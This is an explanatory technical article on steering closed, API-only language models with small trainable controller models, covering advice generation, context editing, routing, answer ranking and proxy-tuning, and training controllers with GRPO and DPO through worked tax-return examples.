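# Steering closed frontier language models with a small open controller model

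## What does it mean to steer a model that can be reached only through an API?

Steering a closed language model means changing its output without changing the model itself. A closed model runs on the computers of its provider (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), which does not release it for others to run. Customers' programs send text to the model and receive text back through an interface called an API. Customers cannot retrain the model, but they can change the text they send and choose among the texts that come back. A second, much smaller model can do part of this work, and customers can train it because they run it themselves.

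A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, about 3.5 characters of English for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text, and further training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. During ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the prompt, the text that the model receives, changes from one request to the next. The prompt has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. For one of OpenAI's strongest models, the window is 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

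An API call is a structured message. According to Google's *Generating content*, a call to a Gemini model contains the model's name and the conversation so far, ending with the latest request. It can also include a system instruction (standing directions from the developer), a set of tools and some settings. The reply contains the text the model generated.

The usual way to adapt a model to a special task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Whoever runs the program therefore needs the weights. Someone with an open-weight model can run the program on their own computer or on rented machines. Customers of a closed model can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that service, and they have to send the provider their examples.

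### What the APIs expose in December 2026

Google still sells tuning for certain Gemini models and documents three kinds. Supervised tuning uses example answers, and preference tuning uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. For reinforcement learning, the customer supplies up to 16 scoring functions, and the service trains a small set of extra weights to raise the combined score.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to its deprecation schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic's API offers no fine-tuning at present, though its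 glossary says interested customers can ask their contact at the company. Amazon's cloud platform does offer Claude fine-tuning, but in mid-2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. In most cases, then, a new customer can specialise a current frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic only through the prompt.

All three providers return finished text and accept system instructions. A customer can also send the same prompt many times and compare the answers, which can vary because generation involves chance. Getting several answers from one call is harder. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs built for OpenAI's interface call Claude, but only with one output per request. Google's generation settings include a candidate count, but its newer Interactions API has dropped it. In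 *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, LossFunctionary pointed out that the new interface also lacked token probabilities, and someone replied that this was "working as intended".

At every step, a model computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities, which APIs return as logarithms (logprobs), would give a controller more information than the text alone, because they show how strongly the closed model favoured its answer. Early work on closed models could often use logprobs, but they are mostly unavailable from the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for logprobs and temperature, which controls randomness, from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so requests to them must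 always omit these settings. The same restriction presumably applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which also reject "none". Cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna still accept it. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for logprobs, while Google's older interface has a setting for them.

Providers also withhold their models' reasoning. Current models reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens as output. OpenAI never returns the raw text, only a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar rule. A different model writes the summary, recent Claude models omit even the summary by default, and a prompt that tries to get the model to include its reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google offers thought summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later.

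Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API discards the model's stored reasoning if the customer's program inserts or edits text that came before it in the conversation. A controller can therefore add advice at the end of the conversation during a long task without losing any of this reasoning, but if it rewrites an earlier tool result, the closed model continues without the reasoning that followed. OpenAI counts such removals among its safeguards against distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs.

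### The controller and its loop

A controller is a small model, trainable by its user, that controls a closed model's input or selects which of its outputs to pass on. In the simplest design, the controller writes advice for the closed model. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such controllers from small open-weight Qwen models in *How to Train Your Advisor*. They call the controller an "advisor" and the closed model a "student", which can be confusing because the student is usually far more capable.

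One of their tasks was translating into English from Kalamang, a language with so little written material that general-purpose models have had almost no training on it.

1. The program takes an input: a Kalamang sentence, together with known translations of similar fragments.
2. The controller reads the input and writes advice for that one sentence.
3. The closed model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, receives the sentence and the advice and produces a translation.
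4. A scoring program compares the translation with a reference translation and returns a number for how closely the two strings match.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the controller's weights so that advice of the kind that led to high scores becomes more likely. The closed model stays exactly as it was.

The loop then repeats, in this case across 200 training sentences. After training, only the first three steps remain, and the user no longer needs reference translations.

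Researchers describe this loop in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it tries. The controller is the policy, the rule that maps a situation (the input) to an action (a piece of text). The reward is the score that training tries to raise, and it comes from the closed model's final output. The controller is therefore rewarded for advice that improves the translation, whether that advice reads well or looks odd to a person.

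The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the controller to imitate examples. SFT is simpler, but someone has to supply the examples, and good advice for a language model is hard to recognise in advance. OpenAI recommends giving its reasoning models a clear goal and firm constraints without prescribing every intermediate step, but a human adviser trying to be thorough might well prescribe too much. Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of good advice, only a way to score the closed model's work. In experiments by Asawa and colleagues, the controller's advice was vague at first but became specific enough to act on after training.

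### One prompt for every input, or advice for each

People tried to automate prompting well before anyone trained advisors. Most of that work is static prompt optimisation, which searches for one fixed prompt to put before every input of a task. A leading example is GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. It samples records of the model's attempts, has a language model reflect on them in words, revises the prompt and tries again. The final prompt is readable and needs no second model to run, but it gives the same instructions for a sentence with an unusual verb as for one with an unusual noun.

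A prompt found by a trained model can still be a single prompt for a whole class of problems, as in PRewrite, a 2024 method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite prompts.

Asawa and colleagues compared their controllers with GEPA on two tasks, giving GEPA as many reward evaluations as the controller's training used. The second task was to calculate the tax a person owes from a profile and the complete filing instructions. For this task, the closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, made a first attempt, the controller commented on it, and the closed model revised its answer.

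| Set-up | Kalamang translation (string-match score) | Tax calculation (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model alone | 33.1 | 64.8 |
| With an untrained controller | 33.2 | 52.0 |
| With GEPA | 33.0 | 58.4 |
| With a trained controller | 45.8 | 76.8 |

A human expert scores 51.6 on the translation task, so the trained controller closed about two thirds of the gap. The tax result is less certain because the test set had only 25 cases. Each case is worth four points, and the gain over the closed model alone is about three cases.

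The untrained controller is as important a comparison as GEPA because, like the trained one, it writes new advice for each input. It added nothing on Kalamang and made results worse on taxes, so writing advice for each input is not enough. Such advice helped when the controller's weights had learned something about the task. Asawa and colleagues similarly argue that weights can hold more than a fixed text can. GEPA is a fair baseline for testing that claim, but perhaps not the hardest one to beat. A million-token context window has room for an entire grammar book, and a fixed prompt that included one might score much higher than 33 on Kalamang.

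Asawa and colleagues did not run GEPA on a third task, fixing software bugs, because of the cost and because GEPA is not designed for tasks with many turns. Instead, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a fixed instruction to be efficient. This made no measurable difference to the model, which took 19.1 steps per bug on average. A trained controller that gave new advice every five steps reduced the average to 14.4, while the share of bugs solved stayed at 61.2 percent.

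### Why people build controllers

The clearest motive is specialised knowledge, such as knowledge of Kalamang. Another is personal preference, when users recognise a good answer but have never written down their criteria. On such tasks, Asawa and colleagues report that GPT-5 earns 85 to 100 percent of the possible reward with a controller, compared with 40 to 60 percent with static optimisers. A third motive is cost, since a small model is cheap to train and run and may save calls to an expensive one. A fourth is privacy. Users may want to keep their records with the controller and pass on only what a request needs, although in the basic loop above the provider still receives the whole input. The last is independence from any one provider, because users keep the controller as a file of their own, while a model fine-tuned at OpenAI becomes unavailable when OpenAI retires its base model.

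For reasons of cost and independence, some developers also use a similar-looking arrangement with the roles reversed, in which the open model does the work and the large closed model gives advice. "Advisor" then means the large model, whereas in Asawa and colleagues' work it means the small one. With a controller, the closed model produces the answer, and the small model needs to know only what will help the closed model. In the reversed arrangement, the open model has to be good enough to produce the finished work itself, even if it can call for help when it gets stuck.

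Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains open models, tested the reversed arrangement on 100 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, Harvey's collection of legal assignments. A task counts as passed only if the document meets every criterion on an expert's checklist. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 did the research and drafting and could call Claude Opus 4.7 at any point, which it did an average of 0.83 times per task. The pair passed 18 tasks for $368, while Opus 4.7 alone passed 14 for $954 and GLM 5.1 alone passed 12 for $121. Fireworks has a financial interest in open models doing well. The pair's four-task lead over Opus could easily be chance, but the saving is too large for that. GLM 5.1 alone met 89 percent of the checklist criteria, close to the 91 percent for Opus, so the test gives little indication of how a much smaller model would perform in its place.

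## At which points can a small model intervene in a large model's work?

A controller can act before a closed model starts work, during the work, or afterward. It can also choose which of several models does the work. Other methods adjust the choice of each token, but the strongest closed models no longer expose the numbers these methods need.

An invented tax return, similar to the tasks on which Asawa and colleagues tested their controllers, illustrates each design. The filer has a salary, a small side business and two children, aged 12 and 17. The written rules tax the business profit separately, let the filer deduct half of that tax from income, and grant a credit for each child under 17. Without a controller, the closed model makes the plausible mistake of claiming the credit for both children.

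| Where the controller acts | What it reads | What it produces | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The input | A hint, a rewritten prompt, a strategy or a choice of settings | The ability to send text |
| Between calls | The input and the work so far | Follow-up advice, the next subtask or an edited history | Control of the program that runs the conversation |
| Across models | The input, sometimes with earlier answers | The name of a model, or a workflow for several models | API access to each model |
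| After the call | The input and one or more finished answers | A ranking or a correction | Finished text, and enough calls to get several answers |
| Below the text | The closed model's score for each possible next token | Adjusted scores | Token probabilities at every step |

### Before the call

The lightest intervention adds a hint to an otherwise unchanged prompt. *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used T5 models with 220 million and 750 million weights to write hints for ChatGPT and two older OpenAI models. For a news article, the hint listed keywords that the summary should contain. For a reply in a dialogue, it was a set of labels for what the reply should do. On the tax return, the hint might be "business profit; half deduction; one qualifying child". Such a hint takes little compute to produce, but someone has to decide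 in advance what kind of hint suits the task.

Other controllers replace the prompt. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to rewrite the user's prompt. To make the training data, they showed ChatGPT a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and asked it to rewrite the prompt to request the qualities that made the preferred answer better. About 14,000 such rewrites taught the small model what people generally like in an answer. The rewriter works with any task and any closed model, and its prompts won more comparisons than the originals with all five commercial models tested. But general preferences are a weak guide to tax law. They would probably lead the rewriter to request a line-by-line calculation, but not specifically to mention the age limit.

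PRewrite does learn from the task itself, and it uses the same prompt for every tax return. That prompt could warn about the age limit, but the warning would also appear for filers without children.

The two-step version of Asawa and colleagues' Advisor Models method, which they used for Kalamang, belongs here, and its advice can take any shape. Some designs from 2026 restrict the advice again. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a small advisor fills in a form whose fields mostly take values from fixed lists. One field selects an overall strategy, and another selects from a catalogue of specific fixes, which Koyluoglu compiled by analysing the larger model's failures on training examples. One fix for database queries, for instance, is to convert whole numbers to decimals before dividing. A program then turns the form into text and adds it to the prompt.

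For the tax return, the advisor might select "work through the rules in order" and "check each child's age against the limit" on the form. It can pick the wrong fix this way, but it has little room to invent a tax rule. It can also select a default strategy that adds nothing, which is the right choice when the larger model already does well. Koyluoglu found that input-specific facts helped only when the advisor could read them in the input. By that finding, it would help for the advisor to point out the children's ages, but not to supply a rule missing from the instructions.

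*ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the form of the advice for a different reason. Its controller, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, writes a strategy that a cheap Claude model then carries out. The paper defines a strategy's *executability* as the probability that the larger model can carry it out successfully. A correct strategy can still have low executability if it is vague or assumes a step that the larger model gets wrong. The controller has to put its strategy in a marked block that a program can find, and training penalises it for including the final answer there.

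A controller can intervene by choosing the settings under which the large model runs, without writing any text. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), the controller picks one of 729 configurations for a frozen agent (a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results). Each configuration combines a prompt style with settings for tools, memory, planning, verification and the number of steps allowed. The controller can be as simple as a linear formula over features of the task. It could switch on verification for any tax return with business income, but it could not specify what the closed model should verify.

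### Between calls

In the two-step form, the controller receives the tax profile and the rules but none of the closed model's work, so it has to predict which mistakes the closed model will make. In the three-step form, which Asawa and colleagues used for taxes, the controller comments on a complete first attempt. It only has to detect errors in that attempt, such as two credits when the profile lists one child under 17. Asawa and colleagues describe this as turning the controller from a generator into a verifier. They report that controllers learned the tax task better this way than in the two-step form, but give no figures for the comparison.

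Checking can be as hard as doing the work. The controller can catch an arithmetic slip in the tax on the business profit only by repeating the calculation, and a mistaken objection can lead the closed model to abandon a correct answer. Something like this presumably happened with the untrained controller, which lowered accuracy on the tax task even though it saw the first attempts. The three-step form also takes two calls to the closed model for every return. During training, the program can make fewer calls by generating the first attempts once and reusing them.

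The controller can also give the large model the work in pieces. *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained a controller that breaks a reasoning problem into subproblems, or writes a high-level plan for a planning task. On the tax return, the pieces might be the business profit, the tax on it, the taxable income and the credits. If the result fails, the controller can revise its guidance and let the closed model try again, up to a fixed number of rounds. This requires a signal of failure, which a simulated environment can provide immediately. For a tax return, that signal comes only when the tax office replies.

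During a long job, such as fixing a software bug, the controller can give advice many times. In the multi-turn form of Advisor Models, the closed model takes a number of actions (five in the bug-fixing experiment), the program sends those actions and their results to the controller, and the controller writes the next piece of advice. Shorter intervals would give the controller more influence but require more calls to it.

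A fixed schedule ignores whether the closed model needs help. An alternative is to let the closed model request it, by offering the controller as a tool alongside others such as file search or a calculator. Asawa and colleagues found that frontier models rarely called the controller, and they could not train those models to call it more often. The approach worked better in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), which described the tool in the agent's instructions and allowed up to three requests per task. The trained 4-billion-weight critic raised success on multi-step questions for all four agents tested, so the agents must have called it at least some of the time. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because none of the four agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Polezhaev and colleagues also note that a well-chosen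 schedule sometimes works better than requests.

*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller decide instead. Before every response of Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, a controller with 8 billion weights either writes advice or outputs a marker meaning "no advice". It might output the marker while the closed model adds up the salary, then write advice when the model reaches the credits. The advice appears in a single request and is then removed from the conversation, so old advice doesn't pile up. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API would presumably treat that removal as an edit to earlier text and discard the model's stored reasoning.

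Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion weights to comment on coding agents' work every five or ten steps. The critics check for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and add a sentence or two of guidance for each one they find. They are not supposed to suggest code. For the tax return, a critic would be allowed to write "recheck who qualifies for the credit" but not to supply a corrected line of the form.

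Gandhi and colleagues showed the reason for this rule when they tested a much stronger critic, Claude Opus 4.6, on a sample of 50 bugs. When the critic could give details, more than 30 percent of the lines in the final fix were copied from its text in 23 of the 50 cases. With only high-level comments, this happened once. The detailed comments also led to more solved bugs, 32 against 22, so they work well if the critic is the better programmer, which a small controller usually isn't. Critics with 8 billion weights did slightly better after training on high-level comments than on detailed ones, but the difference was only three to six bugs out of 500, too small to establish which training works better.

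The same problem can appear even when no one asks for details. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that on a short task with no tools, a critic's best policy may be to solve the task itself and tell the agent to copy the solution. If a controller could work out the tax reliably, its most useful advice would be the final figure, and the closed model would contribute nothing.

### Editing what the closed model reads

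Besides adding advice to a conversation that may already be very long, a controller can remove text from it. Several groups tried this in 2026 because agents fill their context windows with old search results and files.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, put a model with 0.6 billion weights between a coding agent and its files. They had found that reading files and directories accounted for 76 percent of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 used when fixing bugs. The agent can attach a question, such as "How is authentication handled?", to each request for a file. The small model then scores every token of the file for relevance to the question, averages the scores over each line and passes on only the lines above a threshold. If the agent attaches no question, it gets the whole file. With the pruner, Claude used 23 percent fewer tokens and solved about as many bugs.

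A pruner for the tax rules would drop the pages on farm income and foreign pensions. It only deletes text, so it can't introduce a false rule, but it could easily drop the line with the age limit. The limit would then be missing from the closed model's input unless the model requested the full text.

*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller far more freedom. Its 4-billion-weight manager can rewrite, merge or delete any message in the agent's history before the next step. It can also change whether a message appears to come from the system, the user or the agent. The manager had no instructions about what to keep, but in successful runs it often maintained a compact note just after the task description, with the requirements, the useful evidence and the candidates already ruled out. For the filer, the note might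 record that the business tax is done and that only the younger child counts.

The manager also learned to leave different amounts of context for different agents. It left about 1,900 tokens for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest of the four agents when run without a manager, and about 7,000 for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest. Yi and colleagues conclude that stronger agents can use more raw material, while weaker ones need more compression. This pattern is plausible, but results from four agents, all doing search tasks, are not enough to establish a rule, and they did not test coding agents.

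The two designs also differ in what they require of the API. SWE-Pruner filters text before it enters the conversation, so earlier messages stay the same, whereas the manager changes messages that the closed model has already read. Each change prevents the provider from reusing stored calculations for everything after it, and under OpenAI's rule for GPT-6.2, it would also cause stored reasoning to be lost.

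A developer with access to an agent's weights can train it to manage its own context. *AutoCompact* (2026) teaches coding agents when to replace their history with a summary and how to continue from it. Customers of a closed model can't train it this way. The coding programs Codex and Claude Code compact the conversation automatically, but they do it when the context window is nearly full, whether or not that is a good moment to stop and summarise.

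### Across models

In all these designs, the customer has already chosen a closed model. A router makes that choice for each input. It reads the task and outputs the name of a model, so it needs access to several models, but only the access a normal customer has. RouteLLM and FrugalGPT are well-known early systems that divide queries between models of different cost. A router might send a return with only a salary to a cheap model and the return with the side business to an expensive one.

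It is hard to predict from the input alone which model will succeed. Koyluoglu had the same difficulty choosing between strategies for a single model, and found that advice on what to cover and where to look improved results beyond what choosing a strategy achieved. A cascade relies less on prediction because it tries a cheap model first and moves on to an expensive one if a confidence score is low or several answers disagree. It could still miss the mistake about the 17-year-old, because a model that misreads a rule may do so confidently every time.

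An orchestrator writes a whole workflow. It might assign one model to extract the figures from the filer's documents, a second to do the calculation, and a third to check each claimed credit against the rules. It sets each model's instructions and chooses which earlier results that model receives. Conductor, Trinity, Fugu and ToolOrchestra are recent systems that choose or direct other models in such ways. Unlike an adviser to a single model, an orchestrator can work around one model's weakness by giving that part of the job to another.

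### After the call

A program can also sample several answers from the closed model and keep one. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) covers two common versions. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer and needs no controller. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which a small trained model can assign. BBox-Adapter, a 2024 method for adapting closed models, uses a small model to score text that the closed model generates.

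A ranker can only choose among the answers the closed model generates. If all eight answers wrongly claim two credits, the ranker can't pick a correct one. This is the main objection that Li and colleagues raise to adapters that rank answers, and they designed Matryoshka as an alternative.

How much a ranker can help depends on whether the closed model repeats its errors across samples. Suppose the model gets 60 percent of returns right. If it always succeeds on the same 60 percent and always fails on the rest, even a perfect ranker gains nothing from eight samples per return. If every attempt at every return has an independent 60 percent chance of success, at least one of the eight answers is correct with probability 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9 percent. Real models fall between these extremes. A slip in arithmetic may well disappear on the next attempt, but a misreading of the age limit probably won't.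 Majority voting makes that kind of error worse, since more samples only confirm the most common answer.

The prompt and the selection method therefore affect each other. A prompt that produces varied answers can be worse than another prompt when the program takes a single answer, but better when it takes the best of eight. A related theoretical analysis in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization* finds that optimising the prompt without considering how the program later selects among answers can lead to the wrong prompt.

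A controller that corrects answers can exceed the ceiling, because it can write the one-credit return that the closed model never produced. However, the small model must then get the tax right. If it sends its objection back to the closed model instead of editing the answer, the design becomes the three-step form of Advisor Models.

### Below the text

Every design so far treats text as the smallest unit of control. Another group of methods works on the probabilities from which a model draws each token. Proxy-tuning is a good example. It takes two copies of a small open model, fine-tunes one of them on the task, and measures what the tuning changed. It then applies the same change to the large model. For each possible next token, the combined score is

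large model's score + (tuned small model's score − untuned small model's score).

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the large model is about to write the number of qualifying children and gives "2" a probability of 60 percent and "1" a probability of 40 percent. Training on tax returns has raised the small model's score for "1" by one unit relative to "2". Adding that unit to the large model's score for "1" multiplies the odds of "1" against "2" by *e*, about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which gives "1" a probability of 64 percent. The program draws a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

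The program therefore needs the large model's scores at every step, before the model chooses a token, and all three models must use the same list of tokens. Koyluoglu notes that proxy-tuning depends on access to the large model's output distribution, and Lingam and colleagues make the same point about two older methods, FUDGE and DExperts. A text-only API returns an answer only after every token has been chosen. Even an API that reports probabilities for the few most likely tokens helps mainly with very short answers, since a long one would need a new call for each token. Reasoning models add another obstacle, because they may choose the number of children in hidden reasoning, long before the number appears in the answer.

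A small controller can still use its own token probabilities when the large model is closed. During training, Agrawal and colleagues estimate which pieces of advice affected the closed model's response. They can't get the probability of that response from Gemini or Claude, so they use the controller to calculate the probability of the recorded response with and without the advice. A large difference suggests that the advice mattered, although it shows only how the small model's prediction changed.

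## How is a controller trained when no gradient passes through the API?

Fine-tuning calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. When a controller writes advice and a closed model writes the answer, the calculation would have to run from the answer back through the closed model to the advice. The API returns only text, so this calculation is impossible.

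Reinforcement learning can train the controller without a gradient through the closed model. It treats the closed model as part of the environment, as a program learning to play a video game treats the game. Training requires a score for the closed model's answer and access to the controller's weights, but not knowledge of how the closed model turns advice into an answer.

A little algebra shows why that is enough. Suppose that for a given input the controller writes advice *g* with probability p(g), and that this advice earns an average reward of u(g). The controller's expected reward is

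J = sum over all possible advice of p(g) × u(g).

Changing the controller's weights changes p but not u, since the closed model stays fixed. The gradient of J is therefore

the average, over advice the controller writes, of u(g) × the gradient of log p(g).

The program can calculate the gradient of log p(g) exactly, because p(g) depends only on the controller. It estimates u(g) by sending the advice to the closed model and scoring the result. The score is a single number for a whole text, so it doesn't show which words of the advice mattered, as a gradient through the closed model would.

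Asawa and colleagues compared this indirect approach with direct training on an open model that allowed both. On Kalamang translation, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 31.2 without further training and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own weights. With its weights frozen and a trained 3-billion-parameter controller advising it, the model scored 39.0, a gain about 70 percent as large as the one from direct training. The scores from both methods were still rising when training stopped.

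### Matryoshka Pilot: pairs of good and bad guidance

The Matryoshka controller, published in its final form as *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), learns from comparisons. The state initially contains only the task description. The controller's action is a complete piece of guidance, such as a list of subproblems. The environment, which includes the closed model, returns an observation that shows whether the guidance worked. The program adds both to the state, and the controller tries again if the attempt failed.

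The controller first learns by imitation, because a general-purpose small model has had little training in writing guidance. GPT-4 writes guidance for a small set of tasks, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the controller more likely to produce each token of that guidance, given the task and the tokens before it. This gives the controller a reasonable start, but GPT-4's guidance may not help the closed model.

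To find out which guidance helps, the program has the controller interact with the closed model for up to *T* rounds on each task, and repeats the whole interaction *K* times with some randomness. This produces up to K × T pieces of guidance per task, each labeled 1 if the closed model then succeeded and 0 if it failed. The program then draws a good piece, g⁺, and a bad one, g⁻, for the same task.

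Li and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, DPO tries to reduce the loss

−log σ( (1/η) × ( log( p(g⁺) / q(g⁺) ) − log( p(g⁻) / q(g⁻) ) ) ).

- p(g) is the probability that the controller in training gives to guidance *g*.
- q(g) is the probability that a frozen reference controller gives to the same guidance. The ratio p/q therefore shows how much training has raised or lowered it.
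- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- 1/η sets the price of moving away from the reference. If it is large, a small shift in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down, so the controller stays close to where it started.

At the start, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the good guidance and halves that of the bad guidance, with 1/η set to 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

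This formula contains no reward term because the controller's own probabilities can take the place of a separate reward model. DPO starts from the goal of maximizing reward minus 1/η times a measure of the distance from the reference. The best controller for this goal gives each piece of guidance a probability p(g) proportional to q(g) × exp(η × u(g)). Solving for the reward gives u(g) = (1/η) × log( p(g) / q(g) ), plus a constant that is the same for all guidance on that task. In the standard model of pairwise preferences, the probability that g⁺ beats g⁻ is σ( u(g⁺) − u(g⁻) ). The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the expression inside the loss.

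DPO needs one success and one failure on the same task, but a task that is too easy or too hard produces only one kind. Li and colleagues therefore train the controller in rounds. After each round, the updated controller becomes the new reference model and generates new guidance, which joins the pool from earlier rounds. A task that produced only failures at first may later produce a success to pair with them.

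The benefit of repeating the round of DPO is not well established. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the closed model does chores through text commands, the system completed 109 of 134 tasks with an untrained controller, 118 after what appears to be the SFT stage alone, 127 after one round of DPO, and 128 after two.

### GRPO: eight pieces of advice for one input

DPO reduces each outcome to good or bad. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Asawa and colleagues used for Advisor Models, can also use scores in between. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method. GRPO compares several attempts at the same input to tell whether a result is better or worse than usual, whereas earlier methods trained an extra model to predict the expected reward.

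Take the tax return with two children, aged 12 and 17. The controller writes eight different pieces of advice, and the closed model completes the return once with each. Two of the eight mention the age limit and lead to the correct tax, so they earn a reward of 1. The other six earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO then gives each piece of advice an advantage:

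advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

The two successes get (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the six failures get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the two successful pieces of advice more likely and every token in the other six less likely, even tokens that didn't affect the result, such as those in a polite opening sentence. Over many tax returns, irrelevant sentences appear about equally often in good and bad advice, so their effects tend to cancel out, while reminders about the age limit keep becoming more likely.

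These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts in calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer, the other common convention, gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate and describes a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

Because the eight attempts are expensive, the program may make several updates from them. To keep these updates from changing the controller too much, it divides each token's new probability by its probability when the controller wrote the advice. Once that ratio has moved beyond a set band in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. Many versions also penalize the controller for moving away from a reference model, as DPO does.

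If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the controller learns nothing from that input. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that this is common on hard tasks, where most attempts earn 0. Before training their bug-fixing controller, Asawa and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without advice five times on each of 100 training problems and kept only the 56 it solved at least once. This suited their goal of making the model faster. For a controller meant to help with harder bugs, the filter would remove useful examples, because it discards every bug the model could solve only with advice.

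Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. One success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each success in an even split gets +1. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens in each text, so it penalizes long bad advice less per token than short bad advice. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects this length bias.

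The user still has to decide what to reward. For taxes, Asawa and colleagues gave 1 for a correct amount and 0 for anything else. For bug fixing, they gave 0 for an unsolved bug and

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

for a solved one. A fix in 20 steps earns 0.75 and one in 10 steps earns 0.875, so saving ten steps is worth far less than solving the bug. But if all eight attempts solve it, GRPO's normalisation stretches the small differences between them to full size. The controller then learns mainly about speed.

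GRPO can only reinforce advice that the controller happens to write. In one experiment, the controller advised a closed model on writing reviews for five simulated users, each with a preferred length that the prompt didn't state. The reward was highest when the review matched that length. For a user who wanted ten words, the controller recommended 500 to 600 words for a review of *Frankenstein* before training and 8 to 10 after. The controller's instructions had told it to think about length. Without that hint, the reward after five passes through the training data was 0.75 instead of 0.94, but it caught up by the twentieth pass.

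### ExecTune: strategies that the closed model can carry out

Asawa and colleagues start GRPO without any examples of good advice. *ExecTune* prepares the controller first. Like Matryoshka, it gets examples from a stronger model, but it tests them on the closed model before using them.

Lingam and colleagues show Claude Sonnet 4.5 a problem with its solution and ask for a high-level strategy. A cheaper Claude model, the one the controller will later advise, then attempts the problem using that strategy. An exact-match check grades maths answers, and unit tests grade code. If the attempt fails, Sonnet revises the strategy using the feedback, and the cheaper model tries again. Only successful strategies go into the SFT data.

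A single success could be luck, so the formal version of the method runs each strategy several times and requires a minimum success rate. For example, a strategy that works 30 percent of the time has only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding in at least four of five trials.

After SFT, the controller writes eight strategies per problem and GRPO improves it further. The reward is

reward = I × ( R + β + γJ − κ × max(0, −ΔR) ).

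*I* is 1 if the strategy is in its marked block and 0 otherwise, *R* is the ordinary task reward, and β is a small bonus for the correct format. Because *I* multiplies everything else, a strategy outside the block gets no reward even if the closed model answers correctly. Without this rule, the controller could stop writing a usable strategy and still be rewarded whenever the closed model succeeded.

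*J* is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which judges whether the strategy is specific and useful. If the strategy contains the final answer, *J* is 0. ΔR is the closed model's reward with the strategy minus its reward without it. If the strategy lowers the reward, ΔR is negative and the last term subtracts κ times the size of the drop. Otherwise, the last term is zero.

To see how the terms interact, take invented weights of β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5:

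| Controller's output | Judge's score | Result with strategy | Result without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful strategy | 0.8 | Right | Wrong | 1.26 |
| A strategy containing the answer | 0 | Right | Wrong | 1.10 |
| A vague strategy | 0.5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 |
| A misleading strategy | 0.5 | Wrong | Right | −0.30 |
| A strategy outside the marked block | – | Right | Right | 0 |

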